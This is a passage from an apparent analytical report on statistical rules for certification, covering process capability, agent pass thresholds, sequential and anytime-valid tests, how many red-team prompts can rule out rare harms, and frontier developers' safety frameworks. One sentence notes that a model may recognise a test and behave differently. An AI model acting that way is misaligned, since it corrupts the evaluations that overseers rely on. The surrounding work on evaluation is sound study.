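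Under proportional costs, K would have to be about 80 to justify a margin of 1.645 standard errors. It would have to be about 102 if the evaluator used minimax regret, which needs no prior and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews this approach.

Jiang and Yang reply that a fixed cost for each error is easy to interpret and suits approval decisions, which already depend on a threshold. A fixed cost is reasonable where the threshold triggers the cost, as when a buyer can cancel a contract if Cpk is below 1.33. It is less convincing where the cost comes from defective parts, which increase gradually as Cpk falls. Proportional costs also have a weakness, because rejecting a good process may delay a product by a month whether the process has a Cpk of 1.4 or 2.0.

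### Choosing the cost ratio

Engineers may also struggle to put a number on λ. Jiang and Yang answer that engineers need only judge how much worse one error is than the other, without giving either a monetary value. They suggest a ratio of at least 20 for safety-critical parts, 5 to 10 for high-volume consumer products, and close to 1 for cosmetic features.

A rough estimate of the ratio λ is often enough, because k changes slowly with it. Doubling λ from 20 to 40 raises k from 1.67 to 1.97, and the Cpk needed with 32 parts from 1.70 to 1.78. The suggested minimum for safety-critical parts still looks low, because at a ratio of 20 an engineer would approve a brake component with a 4.8% chance of being below the required capability. That may be acceptable if the likely shortfall is tiny, but the cost model does not distinguish between small and large shortfalls.

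False acceptances tend to harm mostly the buyer, and false rejections mostly the supplier. A buyer unaffected by false rejections has no reason to accept any risk of false acceptance, while a supplier unaffected by false acceptances would prefer no margin. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that requires an economic analysis. ISO 14253-1 applies a probability of 95% unless the buyer and supplier agree on a different one in writing.

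## How the rules behave as the sample grows

The cost ratio fixes k, the number of standard errors by which a system's score must exceed the threshold. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so under a conservative rule a system needs a lower score to pass a long test than a short one.

### The effective boundary

Jiang and Yang give the acceptance probability of the margin rule as approximately

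Φ( √n (C − C₀)/σ − k ).

The effective boundary is where this probability is one half. That happens when the first term, the true capability's distance above the threshold in standard errors, equals k, so

effective boundary = C₀ + kσ/√n.

Four times as much data halves the distance between the boundary and the threshold, and sixteen times as much quarters it.

For a Cpk threshold of 1.33, 32 parts and a k of 1.645, the formula gives a boundary of 1.62. This assumes that the engineer knows the standard error in advance. In practice, the engineer estimates it from the measured Cpk, and the estimate grows with that Cpk, from 0.18 at 1.33 to 0.21 at 1.62. A process that measures 1.62 therefore still fails. It has to measure about 1.69 to pass, and the effective boundary rises to about 1.69 as well. With 512 parts, the formula gives 1.40 and the effective boundary is 1.41, so the difference hardly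 matters.

The next table gives the effective boundary of the exact confidence bound rule for an agent that must succeed on 90% of tasks, with an α of 5%.

| Tasks | Failures allowed | Effective boundary | Boundary from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 4 | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| 200 | 12 | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| 800 | 65 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

Going from 50 tasks to 800 brings the boundary from 6.7 points above the threshold to 1.8, which is close to the predicted quarter.

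Adding a few tasks can make the rule harder to pass. Under the exact rule, the smallest test an agent can pass has 29 tasks and allows no failures. The rule allows one failure from 46 tasks, two from 61, three from 76 and four from 89. Between those sizes, each extra task adds a chance to fail without raising the number of failures allowed. An agent with a true capability of 97.5% passes a 29-task test 48% of the time, a 45-task test 32% of the time and a 46-task test 68% of the time. An evaluator who can run 45 tasks would therefore do better to add one more or run only 29.

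### Where the rules come to agree and where they do not

Unless an agent's true capability is exactly at the threshold, every rule eventually gives the correct result as the number of tasks grows, because the first term in the formula grows without limit while k stays the same. An agent with a true capability of 95% passes the exact rule 28% of the time with 50 tasks, 44% with 100, 80% with 200 and almost always with 800. The same agent passes the plain rule 96% of the time with 50 tasks, so the two rules often disagree about it in small tests, but this becomes rare as the number of tasks grows.

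When a system's true success rate equals the threshold, the plain rule's acceptance probability stays near one half as the sample grows, while that of the conservative rules stays near α. For example, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90% meets a 90% requirement, but a conservative rule with an α of 5% rejects it about 95% of the time, whether the test has 500 tasks or 500,000.

The rules also disagree in a narrow zone around the threshold. Suppose the true capability is C₀ + h/√n for some fixed number h, so that the systems considered get closer to the threshold as the tests get longer. Jiang and Yang show that the acceptance probability then tends to Φ(h/σ − k), which does not depend on n. A real agent's capability does not change with the length of its test, but the calculation shows that a region of disagreement survives at every sample size.

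| Standard errors above the threshold | Plain rule accepts | Conservative rule accepts (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

The two rules disagree most when an agent's true capability is 0.82 standard errors above the threshold, where the plain rule accepts it 79% of the time and the conservative rule 21%. This is a true capability of 93.5% with 50 tasks and 90.3% with 5,000. More data moves the disagreement to agents closer to the threshold but does not make it smaller for them. This matters most if developers stop improving an agent as soon as they think it will pass, since many agents will then be close to the threshold.

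### What happens to the prior

The probability rule also depends on a prior, but for most priors this dependence fades faster than the margin as the test grows. In a large test, a prior density that is smooth and positive around the threshold is almost flat over the few standard errors that matter, so the data determine the posterior's shape. For example, the favourable Beta(19, 1) prior allows only one or two more failures than the uniform prior, and this number hardly changes with the size of the test. With 800 tasks it allows 67 failures instead of 65, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point, while the boundary is still 1.8 points from the threshold.

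With a smooth prior, the probability rule also behaves like the confidence bound at the threshold. If an agent's true success rate is exactly at the 90% threshold, the posterior probability that it meets the threshold is spread about evenly between 0 and 1 across large tests, so it reaches 95% in about one test out of 20.

If a prior gives no probability to a range of capabilities, more testing does not remove its influence. In the earlier pool of 1,000 agents, every agent was either just below 90% or at 95%. An evaluator who uses that pool as the prior can only choose between those two values, and the results of a long test will fit 95% better only if the agent's true capability is above 92.8%. An agent from elsewhere with a true capability of 92% would meet the requirement, but its results would fit the lower value better, and more testing would make the evaluator more certain of rejecting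 it. The prior is harmless if the pool really contains no such agents. An evaluator who isn't sure of that should give the values in between some probability.

### How many tasks a good system needs

A system at the effective boundary has an even chance of being certified, and a developer will want better odds. Let β be the false rejection rate that the evaluator will accept for a system of capability C₁ above the threshold. Let z_α and z_β be the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and β, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the values of σ at C₀ and C₁.

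1. To limit false acceptance to α, the pass mark must be C₀ + z_α σ₀/√n.
2. For the good system to pass with probability 1 − β, the pass mark must be at most C₁ − z_β σ₁/√n.
3. Setting the two equal gives the smallest sample that satisfies both:

n = ( (z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / (C₁ − C₀) )².

For success rates, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The table applies the formula to a 90% threshold and an α of 5%.

| True capability | Tasks for an 80% chance of passing | Tasks for a 95% chance |
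|---|---|---|
| 98% | 59 | 82 |
| 95% | 184 | 291 |
| 92% | 1,303 | 2,208 |
| 91% | 5,393 | 9,297 |

Certifying an agent whose success rate is half as far above the threshold takes roughly four times as many tasks. The largest of the ten agent benchmarks that Asgari and colleagues studied has 607 tasks, so a conservative evaluator could not reliably certify a 92% agent with any of them. The options for such agents are to make many more tasks, build a better agent or accept a high rate of false rejection.

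The formula relies on the normal approximation, so the evaluator should check its result against the binomial distribution. At 184 tasks the exact rule allows 11 failures, and a 95% agent passes 79% of the time, close to the intended 80%. At 59 tasks the rule allows only one failure, and a 98% agent passes just 67% of the time. At 61 tasks it allows two failures, and the same agent passes 88% of the time.

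The same reasoning applies to Cpk, except that the standard error grows with the measured value. The process with a true Cpk of 1.6 that usually fails with 32 parts would need about 110 to pass 80% of the time.

### A third verdict

An evaluator who cannot run more tasks can still distinguish agents that fail from those whose results are inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents have got worse after an update, uses three verdicts. An agent passes if the lower end of its confidence interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

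With 50 tasks, a 90% threshold and exact bounds at 95% on each side, an agent passes with 49 or 50 successes and fails with 40 or fewer.

| True capability | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% | 44% | 56% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 94% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 28% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |

The column of passes is the same as before, so the third verdict certifies no additional agents. The two-verdict rule rejected a 95% agent 72% of the time, grouping it with plainly bad agents. With three verdicts, almost all of those rejections become "inconclusive" instead of "fail". Developers can then tell whether more testing may be worthwhile or whether they should work on the agent first.

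In Bhardwaj's worked example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds on 90% of its trials. The result is inconclusive with 50 or 100 trials, and the agent passes with 200. The example is correct as a comparison of three separate tests, but not as a procedure in which the evaluator keeps adding trials until the interval clears the threshold.

### Why repeated checking breaks the guarantee

A 95% lower confidence bound is higher than the agent's true success rate in at most 5% of tests of any given length, but which tests these are changes with the length. An agent's bound may be correct after 29 tasks and too high after 46 because of lucky results in between. An evaluator who recalculates the bound after every task and accepts the agent as soon as the bound clears the threshold gives luck many chances to produce a wrong acceptance, so the overall error rate can exceed 5%.

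The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the exact rule. Consider an agent just below 90%:

1. It solves its first 29 tasks without a failure 4.7% of the time, and the evaluator accepts it.
2. If it has failed exactly once by then, it may solve the next 17 tasks in a row and reach 46 tasks with one failure. This adds 2.5%.
3. It can pass in the same way at 61 tasks with two failures, at 76 with three and at 89 with four, which adds 1.8%, 1.3% and 1.2%.

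An evaluator who recalculates throughout a test of up to 50 tasks has a false acceptance rate of 7.2%, compared with 3.4% for a single calculation at the end. With up to 100 tasks, the rates are 11.5% and 2.4%. The rate with repeated calculation keeps rising because the measured score's largest deviation from the true capability, counted in standard errors, grows as the test goes on and eventually exceeds any fixed margin. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports experiments on a platform for comparing versions of digital products, in which the false positive rate of a repeatedly checked ordinary test approaches 1. Retesting a rejected agent from scratch causes a similar problem.

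Under the probability rule, by contrast, Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping. If the prior accurately describes the candidates, at most 5% of accepted agents will be bad, even with constant checking. But constant checking still raises the chance of accepting a particular agent just below the threshold. The platform study found that a Bayesian test with an uninformed prior also failed to keep false positives at 5%, and it cautions that such tests are not designed to do so.

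An evaluator can sometimes stop a test early without changing the verdict. With 50 tasks and one failure allowed, the test can end at the second failure, because the agent can no longer pass. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks, the test then ends after about 20 tasks on average.

### Planning a few looks in advance

An evaluator who wants to be able to accept early can divide α among a small number of planned checks, which is called a group sequential design. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that such designs require rigid schedules and careful numerical calibration. In a simple version, though, the only calculation needed is adding up the shares of α given to each check.

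Suppose the evaluator accepts an agent if it solves all of its first 50 tasks, and otherwise tests it on 50 more and accepts it if it fails at most four of the 100. An agent with a success rate just below 90% passes the first check 0.5% of the time and would pass the second 2.4% of the time, so the total false acceptance rate is at most 2.9%. A 98% agent passes 95% of the time, compared with 74% under the single 50-task test, and needs about 82 tasks on average. The evaluator must have all 100 tasks ready but often won't need them all.

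### Tests that can stop at any time

More recent methods let the evaluator check after every task and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, describe the main approach, which treats a test as a series of bets. For the running example it works as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the agent's success rate is at or below 90%.
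2. After each task, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − 0.9), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. The evaluator has to choose λ before seeing the result.
3. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1.
4. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator accepts the agent when it does.

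The 5% limit covers the whole test, no matter when or why the evaluator stops. The limit holds for every bet size, but the size determines how quickly a good agent passes, and the best size depends on how good the agent is.

| Capability the bet is best for | Wealth after a success | Wealth after a failure | Straight successes needed | Successes to make up for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | × 1.056 | × 0.5 | 56 | 13 |
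| 98% | × 1.089 | × 0.2 | 36 | 19 |
| 100% | × 1.111 | × 0 | 29 | impossible |

The last row is the familiar test of 29 tasks with no failures allowed. With smaller bets, certification takes a longer run of successes but is still possible after a failure.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, checked the guarantee by simulation with a threshold of 80%. Across six bet sizes, the false acceptance rate was at most 4.71%. The average time to certification ranged from 14.6 tasks with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, a difference they attribute to choosing the bet badly. However, with the largest bet, an agent must solve at least 14 tasks in a row, and one failure removes 99% of the wealth. An average of 14.6 therefore means that nearly all the certified runs were perfect, and an agent with a true capability of 90% starts with 14 straight successes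 only 23% of the time. An evaluator who does not know which bet to choose can split the starting wealth among several, but the test then takes somewhat longer.

The guarantee doesn't require fully independent results. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it holds as long as a bad agent's chance of success on the next task, given all results so far, never exceeds the threshold. This condition fails in their counterexample, where a single coin toss decides every result in a run. Each task has a 50% chance of success, but a test with a 50% threshold certifies the agent half the time.

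### Wald's test and how much it saves

With the bet from the first row of the table, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the results are for a 95% agent as for a 90% one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, uses this ratio and adds a lower limit at which the evaluator rejects. If the evaluator accepts when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects when it falls to 0.2, an agent at or below 90% passes at most 5% of the time, and a 95% agent is rejected at most 20% of the time.

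In practice, an agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks passes the test about 85% of the time. The test takes about 140 tasks on average for this agent and 80 for one with a success rate of exactly 90%. A fixed-length test with the same chance of passing the 95% agent takes about 207 tasks, though a single run of the first test can last longer than that. Wald's usual formula would set the upper limit at 16 for these error rates. This is a close approximation, but it only guarantees a false acceptance rate of at most 6.25%.

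Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to agents, with a threshold success rate of 90% and a lower rate of 80%. Bhardwaj calculates that a fixed test takes 109 trials, while the sequential test takes an average of 52 if the agent's rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. But Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases, and a fixed test of the same two rates takes 102, so the sequential test needs about half as many trials on average.

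The measured saving was larger. Across three kinds of agent work, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. But every agent succeeded on every trial, so the test always stopped as early as it could. These results show the best case and are weak evidence about agents near the threshold.

AgentAssay also tests for evidence that the agent has got worse, assuming that it is still good, so its 5% significance level limits how often a good agent fails. An agent just below the 90% threshold passes about 95% of the time. This is reasonable for a developer who checks every small update, but an evaluator certifying a system has to do the opposite, assuming that the agent is at the threshold and requiring evidence that it is better.

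### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence interval can also be made wide enough to hold at all sample sizes at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, use one to decide whether a model's error rate is above a threshold, or to estimate it to a chosen precision. In their basic method, the interval extends on each side of the measured rate by

√( (2 ln(log₂ n + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ),

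where δ is the permitted chance of error. The first term in the brackets pays for constant checking, and it grows extremely slowly. They prove that the number of tasks needed to settle a system at distance ε from the threshold is proportional to (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε², and that no method can improve on this in general. The cost of being able to stop at any time is the double logarithm, which rises only from 1.1 to 1.7 when ε falls from 5 percentage points to half a point.

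The constants matter more for short tests. This interval assumes the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is far too pessimistic for an agent that rarely fails. With a δ of 5% and a 90% threshold, an agent that never fails would pass only after about 900 tasks, compared with 56 or fewer under the bets in the table.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar interval to decide whether to certify a model, reject it or continue sampling, based on how often its answers contain invented facts. With a limit of 10% and no such answers, the rule would certify the model after about 300 samples. The interval is slightly too narrow for the paper's stated guarantee, because if the true rate is exactly 50%, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually. Near a 10% limit, however, the interval is wider than the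 guarantee requires.

The full version of Cer-Eval reduces the waste by taking variance into account. It repeats four steps until the estimate is precise enough or the tasks run out:

1. It divides the tasks into groups on which the model seems to perform similarly, based on the results so far.
2. It calculates the average score and its uncertainty in each group.
3. It finds the group where one more result would reduce the overall uncertainty most.
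4. It tests the model on a new task from that group.

Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. When they tolerated an error 1.5 times that of the full test, the method needed 30% to 40% fewer questions on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. It needed only about 10% fewer on AlpacaEval, which compares written answers. When they required the same precision as the full test, the saving on MMLU and MATH was 5% to 10%. These experiments tested how well the method estimates a score, but not pass or fail decisions, where the saving would depend on the model's distance from the threshold. The intervals contained the full-test score in every experiment, although the method permits a 5% error rate, which suggests that they are still wider than necessary.

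When human marking is the expensive part of a test, an AI judge can reduce the number of results that people have to check. Zhou and colleagues combine a judge's predictions with a betting test to decide whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set amount, or neither. People mark a sample of the answers, and the test uses their marks to correct the judge. The usual advice is to have people mark the answers that the judge is unsure about. In simulations, this approach needed more human marks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This is because people then rarely check the answers that the judge is confident about, so one confident mistake would count heavily, and the evaluator can place only small bets in case it happens. Zhou and colleagues instead choose which answers people mark partly by how much damage a mistake could do, and their method needed fewer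 marks in total than the others they tested.

None of these sequential methods works well when very few tasks are available. With only 50 tasks, the bet that is best for an agent with a 98% success rate accepts that agent only 48% of the time, because the agent must solve the first 36 in a row. A single failure among those 36 leaves too few tasks to make up the loss. The ordinary exact rule, applied once after all 50 tasks, accepts the same agent 74% of the time. Sequential testing is useful when the evaluator can obtain more tasks but would rather not pay to run them all.

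## Proving adequacy and proving the absence of harm

When an evaluator wants a system to have a capability, the dangerous error is accepting a system that lacks it, so the conservative rule requires a lower confidence bound at or above the threshold. For a rate that should be low, such as the rate of harmful answers or successful cyberattacks, the dangerous error is clearing a system whose true rate is too high, so the conservative rule requires an upper confidence bound below the limit.

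The mathematics is the same in both cases, but evaluators who are used to asking whether a system has been shown to be capable make mistakes when they ask the same question about an unwanted capability.

### The same ten results under two rules

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate on a certain kind of attack task is 20% or more. The evaluator runs 10 such tasks, and the model succeeds on four. The exact 95% lower bound on its success rate is 15.0%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 69.6%.

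The model's measured rate is twice the 20% limit, but the ten results prove neither that it is dangerous nor that it is safe. The verdict therefore depends on how the evaluator treats inconclusive evidence. An evaluator who declares the model dangerous only if the lower bound reaches 20% will clear it, while one who requires the upper bound to be below 20% will not.

This happens more often with smaller tests. The table shows how often each rule clears a dangerous model, with a true success rate of 40%, and a fairly harmless one, with a rate of 5%.

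| Attack tasks | Lower-bound rule clears the 40% model | Upper-bound rule clears the 40% model | Upper-bound rule clears the 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | never | never |
| 10 | 63% | never | never |
| 50 | 10% | under 0.1% | 96% |

Under the lower-bound rule, a developer who wants a model cleared has a reason to run as few tasks as possible. With a single task, the rule would clear the model even if it succeeded, because one success out of one gives a lower bound of only 5%. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer has to run at least 14 tasks before any result can clear the model, and has a reason to run more.

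The lower bound is still the right tool for someone who wants to prove that a model is dangerous. Five successes out of 10 would give a lower bound of 22%, which is strong evidence against the model. As in the measurement standard for machined parts, uncertainty should count against whoever is making the claim. A developer who releases a model is claiming that it is safe enough, so the burden of proof should fall on the developer. If a wrong release would do far more harm than a needless delay, that is another reason to put the burden there.

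### When a test finds no harm

Safety tests often look for something that should almost never happen, so the usual good result is no harm at all. The upper bound then has a simple formula:

1. If each of n independent trials causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The exact upper bound is the harm rate at which this chance equals the tolerated error α.
3. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n).

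For large n, this bound is close to −ln(α)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a test of 300 prompts produces no harmful responses, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most about 1%. The earlier minimum of 29 tasks for a 90% threshold comes from the same calculation.

The bound rises quickly once harm appears. With 520 prompts it is 0.57% after no harmful responses and 0.91% after one.

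### An audit of eight red-team suites

A red-team suite is a set of prompts that try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates what a clean result on eight widely used suites could establish. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The table covers five of the suites, and some of its figures come from applying Kaur's formulas to the suite sizes. The last two columns give the chance that a model with the stated harm rate would pass by producing no harmful responses.

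| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound if no harm | Passes with harm rate of 1 in 100 | Passes with harm rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

An evaluator needs 299 prompts to limit a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100 to at most a 5% chance of passing, and 2,995 prompts if the rate is 1 in 1,000. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for the 1-in-100 rate, and none is large enough for the 1-in-1,000 rate.

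Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so these figures do not reflect any model's results. Two of the suites are not designed to provoke harm. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Their rows show only what a harm test of the same size could establish.

Requiring zero harmful responses also makes it hard for good models to pass. With 2,995 prompts and a limit of 1 harmful response in 1,000, a model with half the permitted harm rate passes only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 19,400 prompts and could then allow up to 12 harmful responses.

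Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the probability of detecting that fall is 22.6%. A suite can be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% but too small to show that a new version has half the harm rate of the old one.

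Developers rarely publish both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials, which readers need for such calculations. Across nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact figures for both. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate of harmful responses therefore remains unknown, though it matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

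### Why a likelihood ratio asks for more prompts

Kaur also uses a standard based on the likelihood ratio between two possible harm rates, as in Wald's test. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is the worse one are multiplied by

(0.99/0.995)ⁿ.

An evaluator who wants these odds to fall tenfold needs 458 prompts, compared with 299 for the 95% confidence standard. The confidence standard depends only on how often the bad model would pass, while the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the better model would pass, and the better model often fails. With 299 prompts, the 1% model passes 5.0% of the time and the 0.5% model 22% of the time, so a clean result is only 4.5 times as likely from the better model.

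The number of prompts needed therefore depends on the alternative. If the evaluator compared the 1% model with one that never causes harm, 230 clean prompts would be enough for a tenfold change and 299 for a twentyfold change. The two standards agree in that case because a harmless model always passes.

Neither number is more correct, because the two standards test different things, as do the confidence bound rule and the probability rule. Kaur derives the required change in the odds from the prior odds and how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. If the prior odds are even and a false acceptance is 100 times as bad, the odds must fall by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

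Kaur uses the same formula to argue that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful response. With 520 prompts and harmful-response rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of 13.7, and exactly one harmful response shifts them by a factor of 6.8. Both shifts favour the 0.5% model, because the 1% model would produce about five harmful responses on average, so even one is surprisingly few. The claim therefore compares two good results, and it gives a developer no reason to let a clean test cancel out a harmful response found elsewhere.

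### The argument that testing cannot certify very rare harms

Very low harm rates still matter when a model has many users. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day and one answer in 100,000 is harmful, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. Kaur argues that ordinary prompt tests cannot rule out rates this low. The argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator has a fixed scoring rule, which determines what counts as harm and therefore the harm rate p.
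2. The trials are roughly independent, and each one reveals harm with probability p.
3. A clean result is informative only if it shifts the odds between the rate p and a lower rate rp by at least a chosen factor F.
4. The evaluator can afford at most N trials.

Each clean trial shifts the odds by a factor of about 1 + p(1 − r), which is very close to 1 when p is tiny. After N trials, the total shift is about e raised to the power Np(1 − r). This reaches F only if

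p ≥ ln(F) / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 prompts, a required factor of two and an acceptable rate of half the unacceptable one, the smallest unacceptable rate that the evaluator can test for is about 1 in 72,000. For lower rates, even zero failures would not provide enough evidence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they hold. Kaur chose the limit of 100,000 prompts, and an evaluator who ran a million would move the boundary to 1 in 720,000. Agents are expensive to test, so their limit is much stricter. With 500 tasks, the boundary is about 1 in 360. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful would also raise p, possibly above the boundary. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm lies below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

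Where a harm does fall below that threshold, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Road testing of self-driving cars has the same problem. There, engineering evidence could cut the required mileage by three-quarters if the assessor was right to trust it.

### The exception for more discriminating tests

Ordinary prompts are weak evidence because a dangerous model and a safe one both nearly always respond harmlessly. A test that a dangerous model would usually fail and a safe one would usually pass can provide much more evidence per trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the test produces harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it produces harm from a safe one. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

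(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In an illustration with made-up rates, Kaur supposes that a team of skilled attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the dangerous model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 ordinary benchmark prompts and the safe one to 1 in 2,000, the same change would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response.

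A high success rate against dangerous models does not by itself make a failed attack strong evidence of safety. If the attackers also succeeded against safe models 85% of the time, one failed attempt would lower the odds that the model is dangerous only by a factor of 1.5, and five would lower them by a factor of 7.6. The attack success rate that developers often report measures how strong an attack is, but an evaluator also needs to know how often the attack succeeds against safe models.

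The whole attempt counts as one trial here, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, an evaluator who enters 100 into the formula as the number of trials would greatly overstate the evidence. To repeat the trial, a different team must start again without knowing what the first team learned.

The hard part is estimating the two rates. For q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the attackers succeed against it 27 times out of 30, the evaluator has some basis for putting q₁ near 90%, although this estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently. Estimating q₀ is harder still, since it requires models that everyone agrees are safe. If the evaluator knows only an upper bound on q₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the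 evidence.

### What frontier safety frameworks require

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards required at each level. A model that has not reached a level does not need that level's safeguards, so the standard for ruling a level out matters as much as the level itself. Neither Google nor Anthropic sets a numerical confidence level for that decision.

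Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google tests models against "alert thresholds", which leave a safety buffer before the critical levels and should flag a model that may reach one before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts look more closely at how near it is to the critical level. Google gives no confidence level for any of these steps and acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

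A buffer can serve as a statistical margin, but only for a known test size. Suppose a model at the critical level would succeed on 50% of tasks and the alert threshold is 20%. Such a model would score below the threshold 1% of the time on a test of 10 tasks, but 6% of the time on a test of four. The buffer also has to cover any improvement before the next assessment, so not all of it is available for sampling error. Google may also adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level. That may be sensible when they have new evidence, but error rates calculated for the original threshold would no longer apply.

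Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, puts the burden of proof on the developer more explicitly. For each dangerous capability, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic uses numbers to define some capabilities, such as counting a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign that AI has automated AI research. But Anthropic sets no number for how sure a developer must be that a model falls short of a capability, and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide this.

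These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them alone. But if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to requiring a strong argument and to delaying development if necessary. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording also left the required margin to judgement.

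Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. It claims that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Four supporting claims rate this as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but how strong depends on what probabilities the words stand for and whether the arguments could all be wrong for the same reason.

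OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards once a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's decisions under the framework have placed the burden of proof sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other.

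In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, so the lack of proof counted against the model. In the card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, OpenAI concluded that the models had not reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, noting that they had been unable to complete autonomous attacks from start to finish in testing. The strength of this argument from failures depends on how many independent attempts there were and how well they would have exposed a capable model. Ten failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and the upper bound falls below 5% only after 59.

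The evidence on a model can also change within weeks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had previously said only that it might, but concluded that it did after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

### Should there be a numerical standard?

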